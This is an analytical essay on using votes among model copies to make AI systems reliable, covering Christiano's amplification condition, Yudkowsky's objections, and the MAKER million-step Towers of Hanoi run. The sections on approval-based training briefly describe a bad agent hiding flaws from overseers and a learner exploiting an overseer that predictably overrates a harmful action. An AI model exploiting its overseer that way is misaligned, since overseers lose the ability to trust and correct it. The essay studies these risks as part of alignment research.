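The condition treats capability as a single quantity that each round raises or lowers. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, a critique of ALBA, argues that this view of power is misleading, since someone with few resources may still have a lot of influence through knowledge. Christiano replied that he doesn't rely on a one-dimensional model. He calls a system competitive if it can hold its own in every kind of contest, including science, trade, persuasion and war.

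That reply makes the inequality harder to satisfy. If a system has to keep up in every kind of contest, each skill has its own Δ and Δ′, and one mix of votes and capability rounds must work for all of them. Some skills may get worse in both the voting and the capability steps. Christiano's *universality and security amplification* discusses an example from Wei Dai. A translator may know how to translate a French sentence without being able to explain how. If the system splits the sentence so that no copy sees all of it, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system might not know any French and might only be able to recommend a dictionary.

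For translation, then, Δ′ is negative, and no amount of voting can make it positive. Christiano accepts such losses if the system can still learn to use outside knowledge, including that of human experts. This may be reasonable for a research assistant that can hire a translator. Accepting them also means that the Δ′ in his condition has to measure general problem-solving ability, since some particular skills will decline.

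The condition also assumes that R, R′, Δ and Δ′ stay the same as the models improve. More capable agents might spot bad proposals more easily, which would raise R. But a bad agent improves too and may hide flaws better, so it's unclear which effect would be larger. The capability cost could also rise or fall, since better agents may settle simple disagreements faster but propose more complicated plans that take longer to check.

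Distillation gives a more specific reason for R to fall. Suppose the slow system fails at random on some question and its bad answer ends up in the training data. If the fast model learns that answer, every copy will give it, so a vote among the copies can't remove it.

If a fraction ρ of failures hits all copies at once, combining b calls produces shared failures with a probability of about bρε. Voting can't remove these failures, so the failure probability can fall over the cycle only if ρ is less than 1/b. With ten calls, shared failures must make up less than a tenth of all failures, even if good agents recognize all the other bad answers. The limit would be looser if the copies split each question differently, because they wouldn't all meet the same bad answer.

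### What reinforcement learning on approval tolerates

These calculations assume that each new model inherits the failures of the system it imitates. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward, can prevent this, as in Christiano's example of the overseer who fails 1% of the time.

The size of this protection follows from a worst case. Suppose the overseer rates actions between 0 and 1 but fails with probability η, giving a good action 0 and a bad one 1. If the correct ratings are g for the good action and a for the bad one, the average ratings become (1 − η)g and (1 − η)a + η. The good action still earns more if

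g − a > η/(1 − η)

When the failure probability η is 1%, the good action needs a lead of only 0.0101. Ten combined calls that each fail 1% of the time have a combined failure probability of 9.6%, which raises the required lead to 0.106. At 50%, the required lead is 1, the full width of the scale, so no protection remains.

A learner that always found the best-rated action would avoid seriously bad actions. A real learner will sometimes choose badly, say 1% of the time. If one bad call is enough to make the next overseer fail, an overseer built from ten calls to this learner fails 9.6% of the time. The model it trains can still learn to avoid any action rated more than 0.106 below a good one. If that model's own learning errors are again 1%, failures don't build up from cycle to cycle as they do with imitation. In this worst case, the protection would be lost only if each model failed about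 6.7% of the time, because the ten-call overseer would then fail 50% of the time.

However, the combined system still fails about ten times as often as a single call, so a vote may be necessary before anyone relies on its answers. Christiano also notes that capability amplification could make a learner's remaining errors too common. Rewards do little to remove the last failures, because a catastrophe in one decision out of ten thousand lowers the average reward by at most 0.0001.

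The protection also depends on the overseer failing at random rather than predictably on certain actions. The calculation assumes a failure probability of 1% for every action. If the overseer instead always gives the top rating to one harmful action, that action earns the full reward. Reinforcement learning searches for highly rated actions, so it will tend to find such exceptions even if they are rare.

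### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that the parts of the plan could work together. In a critique on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018), an alignment research group he co-founded, he objected that he saw no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" under which the whole scheme works. He thought Christiano's answers to individual problems tended to make other problems worse.

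One variable is how long each agent works. People with months to think could probably solve hard problems together, but developers could not collect enough examples of month-long work to train a model. One-day tasks provide more examples, but Yudkowsky doubted that agents with one day each could produce advanced ideas. He imagined agents who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it, and asked how they would invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus.

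The agents might manage it by following rules that none of them understood. But then no agent would know what the group was doing, and their good intentions would not control the result. Yudkowsky compared this to a group of good people who operate the parts of a computer without knowing what the program does.

Christiano replied that he never claimed a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, a system goes wrong because of specific optimization pressures, and he wants to start with agents that have no harmful pressures and combine them without adding any. He thought the disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be split into pieces, and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

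Another variable is how closely a model has to imitate people. An exact imitation would share a person's good intentions. But Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to produce one would already be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that a weaker AI might produce an imitation that lacked those intentions. Christiano agreed that exact imitation wasn't plausible and relied instead on a stronger overseer with insight into the model's reasoning, and on methods for preventing rare but severe failures. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

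Yudkowsky understood an earlier version of the plan to require a million separate models that check each other. He would have considered a slowdown of about twentyfold, but not a millionfold one. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and no longer favoured that version. He thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the plan.

Voting uses much of such a budget. At q = 0.1, a ten-call cycle needs two rounds of voting, so nine copies of the combined system must answer each training question, which takes ninety calls instead of ten. At q = 0.2, it needs five rounds, or 243 copies. After distillation, the finished model runs without these extra calls, but the developer still has to run them during training.

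Yudkowsky's critique does not address Christiano's inequality, but his objection applies well to it because a developer can't choose the four quantities separately. Longer discussion may raise R, but it also raises Δ. Shorter tasks leave less room for error but also achieve less. Finding a favourable value for each quantity on its own therefore doesn't show that any achievable combination satisfies the inequality, though Yudkowsky did not prove that none does. Christiano accepted the difficulties as legitimate and argued that other approaches to alignment face most of them too. Yudkowsky still recommended funding Christiano's research.

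### Plausible, but not a sure thing

In 2016, Christiano described his condition as quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". Later, in *universality and security amplification*, he called reliability amplification "probably possible", reasoning that a large group of mostly good agents is very unlikely to contain more than one bad member. This supports the hope that groups with several bad agents are rare. But R is a constant because of groups with exactly one bad agent, and he doesn't estimate how well the other agents would handle the bad one or how much capability the group would lose by voting.

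*Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* explains why such estimates are hard to get by theory alone. A formal analysis of capability amplification would need a model of people as reasoners with limited computing power, and no existing model would show that a tree of such people works. The critique adds that claims of plausibility are hard to act on because they rarely come with a detailed account of why they should be true. Christiano replied that he was aiming for plausible empirical assumptions supported by very good evidence, and that he didn't expect the arguments to remain as weak as they were.

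Some of that evidence could have come from experiments. In an OpenAI post about iterated amplification, Christiano and Amodei wrote that they had explored their methods only "in a preliminary way" and were working on more realistic problems. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues published toy experiments that trained models in a loop without a vote, so the experiments could not measure R or Δ. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a later essay, looks back on the iterated amplification programme as work from the 2010s.

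## Where to place the votes in a tree of questions

Votes can also protect a single answer that a developer assembles from many calls, without any training. The developer must choose between one vote on the finished answer and many votes on its parts. Christiano's 2016 code applies the vote before it builds the HCH tree, so there is a vote at every question (node) in the tree.

Christiano published no comparison with other placements. The figures below are calculated from his setup and the majority formula, except where a paper is named.

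### One vote at the end or a hundred along the way

Suppose a task takes 100 calls, each call independently fails 1% of the time, and any failure spoils the result. A single run fails 63% of the time. With 300 calls, a developer could run the whole task three times and take the majority of the final answers. But 63% is above the failure threshold of 1/2, so the vote raises the failure probability to about 70%.

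The developer could instead make each call three times and pass on only the majority answer. Each step then fails 0.03% of the time and the whole task 2.9% of the time, for the same 300 calls. Placements in between give results in between:

| Calls between votes | Number of votes | Whole task fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 20 | 13% |
| 10 | 10 | 23% |
| 25 | 4 | 42% |
| 50 | 2 | 57% |
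| 100 | 1 | 70% |

With n calls in total and g calls between votes, the task fails with probability about 3ngε², as long as this is small. A vote of three goes wrong only if two copies fail within the same stretch of work, and longer stretches make that more likely.

The table assumes that voting takes no effort and never fails. If each group spends twenty minutes of every hour on discussion, as in the earlier example, and votes on every call, the work of 300 calls takes the effort of 450. Votes can also fail. Chip designers who triplicate a circuit must similarly choose how many sections to divide it into, with a vote after each. *On the Optimal Design of Triple Modular Redundancy Logic for SRAM-based FPGAs* (2007) found that a medium number of sections gave the best protection against faults in the chip's wiring. *Dependability modeling and optimization of triple modular redundancy partitioning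 for SRAM-based FPGAs* (2018) modelled voters that can break down. Four sections did better than two or eight under one model of the other faults, and two did best under another.

The 70% figure also assumes that failed runs all give the same wrong answer. If each gives a different wrong answer, three complete runs with random tie-breaking fail 55% of the time, a small improvement on 63%. Fifteen complete runs would fail only about 1% of the time, because the right answer would almost always appear at least twice. So a vote at the end can work for tasks of moderate length with many possible wrong answers.

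Voting only on the final answer doesn't work for long tasks. If each call has a 1% chance of failing, a run of 1,000 calls comes out right only once in about 23,000 attempts, and a 95% chance of seeing the right answer twice takes some 110,000 complete runs. Taking a majority of five votes on each call would reduce the run's failure probability to about 1%, using 5,000 calls in total.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested voting on each step with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. In each chain of sixteen steps, the model had to apply a simple formula to a number of up to sixteen digits, then apply another to the result, and so on. It got 4.9% of steps wrong, and without voting it completed 51 of 100 chains. With fifteen votes per step it completed all six chains tried, and none of the 96 votes chose a wrong number. Six chains is a small sample, since a method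 that completes only 61% of chains would still complete all six about one time in twenty. Voting only on the final answers of fifteen complete runs would have used the same 240 calls per chain and might have done as well here, because two wrong runs are unlikely to end on the same long number.

Voting on complete runs has done little to improve the accuracy of agents that search for information. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require facts from several articles. Majority votes of three complete runs raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 81.5% to 82.2%, whereas about 91% would be expected if the runs' errors were independent. Mehta attributes the small gains to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a wrong path, so several runs reach the same wrong answer.

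This only partly supports voting on each action, because if most copies would take the same wrong first action, a vote on that action chooses it too. On the tasks behind 61% of Claude's errors, its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, so placing the votes better would probably have prevented few of those errors. The share was only 25% for Llama 3.1 70B, so votes along the way could help it more.

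### Copies that share their sub-answers

In a tree, each question above the lowest level splits into b subquestions. Splitting alone does not protect against errors. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) contrasts agent trees with the noisy circuits for which John von Neumann proved that redundancy can overcome unreliable parts. In those circuits, a gate receives several copies of the same signal. In an agent tree, the branches do different subtasks, and the answer needs all of them. Any redundancy has to come from extra copies at each node.

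Voting takes fewer calls if the three copies at a node share their sub-answers. The group asks each subquestion once, all three copies read the replies, and then they vote on the answer to their own question. This triples the number of calls compared with no voting. But if a reply is bad, all three copies build on it, and their vote cannot remove the error. Failures therefore add up over all the nodes in the tree.

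With b = 10 and four levels of splitting, the tree contains 11,111 questions. At ε = 1%, three copies per node are far too few, but a handful more is enough:

| Copies per node, sharing sub-answers | Calls | Top answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,111 | practically always |
| 3 | 33,333 | 96% |
| 5 | 55,555 | 10% |
| 7 | 77,777 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 99,999 | 0.01% |

Each additional pair of copies makes the vote at a node about thirty times less likely to be wrong, which is enough to offset a tree thirty times as large. The number of votes needed per node therefore grows with the logarithm of the tree's size. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) derives the same law for long chains.

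Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this law for a chain of n steps. Let γ be the lead of the right answer over the most likely wrong one (a lead of 0.5 if they come up 75% and 25% of the time), and let A be the number of possible wrong answers. A plurality vote keeps the failure probability of the whole chain below δ if each step gets at least

2 log(An/δ)/γ²

votes. The proof bounds the failure probability of each step and adds these up, so it covers the nodes of a tree equally well. It is a cautious bound. For two possible answers, ε = 1%, 11,111 nodes and δ = 1%, it asks for 29 votes per node, though seven are enough.

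They also show that no way of counting votes can avoid the logarithm in general. They construct a family of tasks in which a wrong step leads to a state that looks just like a right one. Any method that samples only at the current step, gets no signal of correctness and cannot go back needs on the order of n log(n/δ)/γ² calls on these tasks. The lead γ often matters more than the size of the tree, since halving γ quadruples the number of votes.

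Giving every node the same number of votes is wasteful because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that ten calls out of a hundred fail 10% of the time and the other ninety fail 0.1% of the time. Running three copies of every call takes 300 calls and leaves a 25% chance of failure. Running seven copies of the ten risky calls and one copy of each of the others takes 160 calls and leaves an 11% chance. A developer may not know in advance which calls are risky, but disagreement among the first few copies is a clue. In Mehta's experiment, the four models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where their runs followed at most two sequences of actions, and 41–65% of the time where they followed four or more. Disagreement would not reveal questions that all copies get wrong in the same way.

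Christiano's own scheme appears to share sub-answers. In *alba*, his published code, an agent works by issuing commands, and the command for asking a subquestion starts one new agent and returns its reply. The code's overview describes amplification without the vote, so the placement of the vote here is based on his essay. If a group of three replaces a single agent, it votes on each command, including which subquestion to ask, and all three members see the same reply. His scheme would then need less computation than one without sharing, but errors in sub-answers would reach the whole group.

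A group that notices bad sub-answers could do better than these figures. If the group at each node catches a fraction c of the bad sub-answers and gets them corrected, failures stop building up from level to level when b(1 − c) is less than 1. With ten subquestions (b = 10), the group has to catch more than 90% of the bad sub-answers, which seems demanding, since the subquestions are meant to spare it that work.

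### Copies that ask their own subquestions

The alternative, which takes more compute, is to let each of the three copies ask its own b subquestions. Three new copies answer each subquestion, asking subquestions of their own, and so on down the tree. A bad sub-answer then reaches only one of the three copies, and the other two can outvote that copy.

Let x be the chance that the voted answer to a question is bad. A copy goes wrong if its own work fails, with probability ε, or if one of its b sub-answers is bad, with probability of about bx. If x settles at a stable level in a deep tree, it satisfies

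x = 3(ε + bx)²

This is a quadratic equation in x, 3b²x² − (1 − 6bε)x + 3ε² = 0, and it has a real solution only if 1 − 12bε is at least zero, that is, if

ε ≤ 1/(12b)

With ten subquestions, the threshold is 0.83%, or about 0.85% with the exact formulas. At the threshold, a model's voted answers fail 0.083% of the time, no matter how deep the tree is. At ε = 0.5%, they fail 0.011% of the time.

This limit is looser by a factor of b than the limit on distillation errors in the training cycle, because the copies here vote on each sub-answer before combining them.

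Above the threshold, the failure rate keeps rising as the tree gets deeper, but it rises slowly at first if ε is only slightly above the threshold. At ε = 1%, the top answer fails 0.10% of the time with four levels of splitting, 1% with twelve and 96% with fifteen. A tree of fifteen levels would need more than 10²² calls, so the developer would run out of calls long before reliability became a problem. At ε = 3%, which is well above the threshold, the top answer already fails 99% of the time with four levels.

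These results assume that a vote roughly squares the failure probability. If recognition fails with probability q, the equation becomes x = 3q(ε + bx). The failure rate then stabilizes only if q < 1/(3b), or 3.3% for ten subquestions, however reliable the model is. At q = 0.1, failures roughly triple with every level of the tree. A second round of voting at each node, using nine copies instead of three, would just about stop the growth.

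When failures are independent, separate sub-answers are inefficient. At ε = 1% and four levels, they need 2.5 million calls to reach a failure probability of 0.10%, while nine copies with shared sub-answers reach 0.01% with 100,000 calls.

The argument for separate sub-answers is that failures of different copies may coincide. Suppose ε is 0.5% and 5% of failures at a node affect all its copies at once (ρ = 0.05). With shared sub-answers, these joint failures add up over the 11,111 nodes, and the top answer fails at least 94% of the time regardless of the number of votes. With separate sub-answers, the failure probability settles at about 0.06%, because a question on which all copies fail spoils the work of only one copy on the level above.

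This advantage depends on the three copies asking different subquestions, so that they don't all receive the same bad answer. Even a simple cache can remove the advantage. Christiano's code includes a version that replaces learning with a cache, which stores an agent's response to each input and repeats it when the input recurs. Three copies that ask the same question in the same words would then receive the same answer. A developer who wants separate sub-answers would therefore want the copies to divide the problem in different ways, although this may make their answers harder to compare.

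### What a million calls can buy

Calls spent on votes are no longer available for splitting the question further. With ten subquestions per question and three copies per vote, the costs are:

| Levels of splitting | Lowest-level questions | Calls without votes | Shared sub-answers | Separate sub-answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,111 | 3,333 | 83,793 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 11,111 | 33,333 | 2.5 million |
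| 5 | 100,000 | 111,111 | 333,333 | 75 million |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1.1 million | 3.3 million | 2.3 billion |

A budget of about a million calls is enough for six levels without votes, or five with votes and shared sub-answers. With separate sub-answers, it is enough for four levels if a single copy answers the top question, which brings the total to 838,000 calls. If three copies answer the top question, the budget is enough for only three levels.

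For a given number of calls, sharing reduces the tree's depth by a fixed number of levels, because it multiplies the total number of calls by the number of copies. Nine copies at each node of a five-level tree take 999,999 calls, and at ε = 1% the top answer fails about 0.14% of the time. A developer who can rely on independent failures thus gives up one level in six to get an answer that is almost always right. The six-level tree without votes has a larger reach, but it almost never answers correctly at the same ε.

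With separate sub-answers, the number of calls grows as (3b) to the power of the depth, so voting removes a share of the levels, and the number lost grows with the call budget. At b = 10, that share is about a third. With nine copies per vote, which a recognition failure of q = 0.1 would require, a million calls cover only about three levels, even if only one copy answers the top question.

Wider splits lose less depth but require a more reliable model. If each question splits in two, the failure threshold is 4.2%, but a million calls reach only about 200 lowest-level questions. If each splits into a hundred, a million calls reach about 70,000, but the threshold falls to 0.083%, and each copy has to combine a hundred answers without making more mistakes than with two. Whether the levels add any capability depends on how much information is lost between them, which this count ignores.

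### Steps that no vote can cover

The arithmetic applies only if the copies' answers to every question can be compared. A program can count identical strings when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice options. *PoTRE* (2026) did this for two benchmarks with structured answers, but for long answers to finance questions it needed an additional model call to find the most common answer. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) calls a majority vote undefined for free-form outputs.

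A few such steps can undo most of the benefit of voting. If 20 of the 100 calls in the first example cannot be put to a vote, the failure probability rises from 2.9% to 20%. One remedy is to move the vote to the next point where answers are comparable. Suppose each of the 20 steps produces a page of notes, and the next call draws a yes-or-no conclusion from it. If each of the three copies writes its own notes and they vote on the conclusion, the failure probability falls to about 4%, again for 300 calls. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) instead splits tasks into units chosen so that several agents produce comparable outputs.

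The way a question is split can also be wrong. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides a tax question into five steps: classifying the transaction, then finding the jurisdiction, the rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer has to account for the tax. A wrong classification can bias every later step. Votes on those steps won't help, because all copies start from the same wrong classification and may all agree on the wrong rate. Votes on the five steps also wouldn't reveal that the transaction required a sixth. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later agents can partly make up for earlier errors, but in this case they would need to question a step that is already settled in the plan.

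Copies that share sub-answers must agree on how to split each question before they ask any sub-questions. The tree with four levels contains 1,111 such splits. If one split in a thousand is still bad after the group votes on it, and any bad split spoils the result, the top answer fails 67% of the time even if every other step is perfect. Copies with separate sub-answers make their own splits, so if one copy splits a question badly, the other two can outvote it. Voting doesn't help if all three copies make the same bad split.

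## Voting on every step of a million-step puzzle

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is close to an ideal case for voting because it divides obviously into steps, and each position has one right next move under a fixed strategy. The player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so twenty disks take at least 1,048,575. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system, MAKER, had made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using a small language model.

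### One move per call

MAKER makes a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next call.

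The split matters because models become less reliable as their output grows. Advanced reasoning models that write out the whole solution in one reply usually succeed with up to five or six disks, but their success rate drops to zero beyond that. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy collapsed when the list of moves was long, even though the prompt included an explicit algorithm. When Meyerson and colleagues instead asked for one move per call, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as they added disks.

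### Sampling until one answer leads by k

A majority vote of five uses five calls even if the first three agree. MAKER instead keeps calling the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, it stops after three replies if they are all the same, but if one reply differs, the winning answer needs four votes.

Suppose each call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same answer. Take any sequence of replies in which the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong replies, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏpʷ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. These are therefore the odds in favour of the right answer, which wins with probability

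1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The failure threshold is 1/2, as in a majority vote between two answers, so a larger k helps only if p is above 1/2. This is the worst case, since wrong replies split among several answers are easier to outvote.

Stopping early saves many calls. At p = 0.9, stopping when one answer leads by three votes gives the wrong answer 0.14% of the time and takes 3.7 calls on average, while a majority vote over seven calls is wrong 0.27% of the time. The rule is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which reaches a given error rate with the fewest samples on average when there are two possible answers.

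### The lead a million moves require

For a task of s moves to succeed with probability t, every vote must go right, so k must be at least

ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

rounded up to a whole number. The expected number of calls follows from the speed of the race. Each call increases the right answer's lead by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. If the right answer almost always wins, reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) calls. For a 95% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, the formulas give:

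| One call is right (p) | Lead needed (k) | Calls per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 |
| 0.51 | 421 | about 21,000 |

The number of calls needed per move depends only slightly on the length of the task and much more on the reliability of a single call. At p = 0.99, a task a thousand times as long would need a lead of six votes instead of four. A model that is right 60% of the time is well above the threshold of 1/2, but it needs seventy times as many calls as one that is right 99.8% of the time. A developer who can make only ten calls per move therefore has a practical threshold of p = 0.9.

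A cleverer way of counting would not help much. The lower bound that Zhao and colleagues prove for their hardest tasks also covers methods that decide after each reply whether to ask again. If a task has n steps and may fail with probability δ, such a method needs at least

n log(n/(8δ)) / (4γ²)

calls on average, where γ is the lead of the right answer in probability, or 2p − 1 when there are two answers. For a task as long as the puzzle, with p = 0.6 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is 92 calls per step, compared with 210 for MAKER's rule. On such tasks, no other rule could cut the cost by more than a factor of about 2.3. A developer who wants larger savings has to make single calls more accurate or find some signal of which answers are correct.

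### Several moves per call

With m moves per call, a reply is entirely right with probability pᵐ. Take as its rival a reply with one particular wrong move and m − 1 right ones, which has probability pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p). The odds between the two are still p to 1 − p, so the required lead hardly changes. But a long reply will often match neither of them. Only a fraction pᵐ⁻¹ of replies count in the race, and the total cost, measured in generated moves, becomes

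s · k / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1))

This grows exponentially with m. At p = 0.99, the effect is small at first and then overwhelming:

| Moves per call | Moves generated per move of the solution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | about 70,000 |

Making ten moves per call costs only about a tenth more than making one. The cost becomes prohibitive once a call contains many more moves than the model can usually make without an error, which is about a hundred at p = 0.99. So the formula gives a strong reason to avoid very long calls, but only a weak one to limit each call to a single move. It leaves out the money that longer calls would save because the program would send the prompt less often. It also ignores the possibility that longer calls could lower p, and it counts only one of the many different wrong replies they allow.

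### The full run

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues first measured error rates on a random sample of moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* projects these costs for a 95% chance of solving the puzzle:

| Model | Error rate per move | Lead needed (k) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
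| GPT-4.1 nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |

GPT-4.1 nano costs a quarter as much per word as GPT-4.1 mini but would cost twelve times as much for the whole puzzle, because its error rate is close to the threshold. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model with published weights in the comparison, got every move wrong, so voting would have failed however large a lead it required.

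The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because the service they used for the cheaper gpt-oss-20B was less dependable. They ran it at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's answers vary only slightly. At a temperature of 1, its error rate rose to 0.40%. Without voting, it would make its first error after about 450 moves on average. By the formula, it would have a 0.6% chance of finishing the puzzle with a lead of two votes and a 98.9% chance with a lead of three, which would take about three calls per move. A majority vote of five would finish 89% of the time and use five calls per move.

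With a lead of three votes, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One success can't establish a success rate of 98.9%, since a system that succeeds half the time could easily have produced it. But it does show that errors coincided rarely enough for voting to make a chain of calls about two thousand times as long as the model could normally complete by itself.

The projections assume that repeated calls on the same move fail independently. To test this, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves. No move went wrong both times. Independent errors would coincide on only 0.05 of these moves on average, so the result is consistent with independence. But each run contained only about 22 errors, and if one error in ten recurred, there would still be no overlap about 10% of the time. A sample of 10,000 also could not rule out a few very hard moves among the million,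 and a single move that the model usually gets wrong would ruin the solution.

### The move that took 18 votes

The full run came close to such a move. MAKER settled the great majority of moves with the first three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that. Step 10,241 took 18 votes. An answer that wins by three after 18 votes can have received at most ten of them, so at least 44% of the replies on this move were wrong, compared with an average of about 0.2%. If the model gave the right answer ten times for every eight times it gave a single wrong one, the first answer to lead by three would be wrong about a third of the time. The risk was lower here because the wrong votes were split between two answers. The researchers drew more samples after the run, and the right answer's lead kept growing.

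The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the published replies, both wrong answers came from reading one peg from the wrong end, taking disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2, and moving disk 13 onto it. The answers differed only in where they placed disk 13 in the new list. MAKER counts the move and the new position together, so it treated them as different answers. A vote on the move alone would have combined their votes. Asking each call to report the position adds another chance for error, but it also makes two mistaken calls less likely to agree.

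To guard against confusion, MAKER also discards any reply that exceeds 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or departs from the required format, and calls the model again. The researchers allowed longer replies in the first two rounds of voting so that they could study them. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter ones. In one discarded reply, the model wrongly treated a disk with another on top of it as movable. It counted three legal moves when the strategy should have left exactly one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

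Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate and didn't reduce the required lead. The larger benefit was fewer shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on no more than one or two moves in the whole run. When the researchers accepted long replies and used a program to repair formatting mistakes, they found far more such moves. Discarding long and misformatted replies removed some of these double errors. If a fraction v of replies passes the filter, the run needs 1/v times as many replies, which is a small increase when v is close to 1. However, the filter only catches confusion that affects a reply's length or format, so a short, well-formatted reply based on reading a peg from the wrong end still counts as a vote.

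### A puzzle with a few hard moves

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same voting rule on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n pieces of one colour and n of another swap sides along a single row by sliding and jumping. Solving it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers again put the strategy in the prompt, made one call per move and required a lead of three votes.

With eleven pieces per side, or 143 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 14% of the time without voting and 76% of the time with it. With twelve per side, voting raised the success rate only from 0% to 16%. These results are much worse than the formula predicts for evenly spread errors. A 14% success rate over 143 moves implies an average error rate of about 1.4% per move. At that rate, voting with a lead of three should solve the puzzle more than 99.9% of the time.

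This happens because errors cluster. On most moves, o4-mini was almost always right, but with twelve or more pieces per side it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Suppose the model makes the same wrong move 60% of the time. Voting then picks that move 77% of the time if the winner needs a lead of three, and 98% of the time if it needs a lead of ten. In Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move with up to twelve disks. This suggests that MAKER's success depended a lot on the choice of puzzle.

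The problem also occurs with other tasks and newer models. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of arithmetic steps, its error rate also varied sharply from one state to another. A developer who knows only the average error rate may therefore choose a k that works for nearly every step and still see the task fail.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy partly reverses the split into single moves. If the first few calls disagree about a move, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The vote then counts the move that each sequence gives for the disputed step. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to detect the error. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle 56% of the time with twelve pieces per side and 76% of the time with thirteen. A unanimous wrong answer still goes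 uncorrected, because only disagreement triggers the longer sequences. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggle with largely different moves, so a vote among several models might get some of the hard ones right.

### How much independence the numbers need

*The Six Sigma Agent* states three assumptions behind this kind of voting: errors in different calls are independent, each call errs less than half of the time, and wrong calls do not systematically agree with each other. The system takes five votes per action and adds more, up to thirteen, when the result is contested. Its developers claim that with models that each err 5% of the time, the system makes 3.4 errors per million actions, a well-known quality standard in manufacturing.

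With independent errors, a majority of thirteen would meet this target, at about one error per million. MAKER's rule would meet it with a lead of five, which takes 5.6 calls on average. But the paper also gives a formula for shared errors, which matches the simple model in which, with probability ρ, a single draw determines whether all copies are right or wrong. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. At that value, the lowest error rate the formula can guarantee is about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million, however many models vote. The true rate could be lower, because a correlation between pairs doesn't mean that whole groups fail together, but the formula doesn't support the claim.

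The paper nevertheless concludes that eleven agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This appears to be an algebra mistake. Solving the formula for ρ gives a maximum of about 0.00005 for thirteen agents. No value is acceptable for eleven agents, because they would make 5.8 errors per million even if their errors were independent. A system that aims for a few errors per million therefore depends almost entirely on how rare its shared failures are.

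The compute used for voting could instead go towards longer thinking. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares a vote among N copies with one agent that thinks N times as long. For large N, voting is more reliable if the copies fail together less often than one agent fails with unlimited thinking. In one of the paper's examples, an agent fails about 16% of the time with normal effort and 8% with unlimited effort. Under the single-draw model, voting is then more reliable for large N as long as ρ is below about one half. The Hanoi measurements also favour voting, because the reasoning model o3-mini made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-4.1 mini, at nearly three times the projected cost.

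### A known plan and one right answer

Every prompt gave MAKER the strategy for solving the puzzle, so it did not have to work one out. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the system as carrying out a known plan and names idea generation and planning as the next step. A short conventional program can also solve Towers of Hanoi with very little computation. The researchers accept this and use the puzzle to study whether models can follow instructions for a very long time. The result provides strong evidence on that question but little about tasks in which the plan itself may be wrong.

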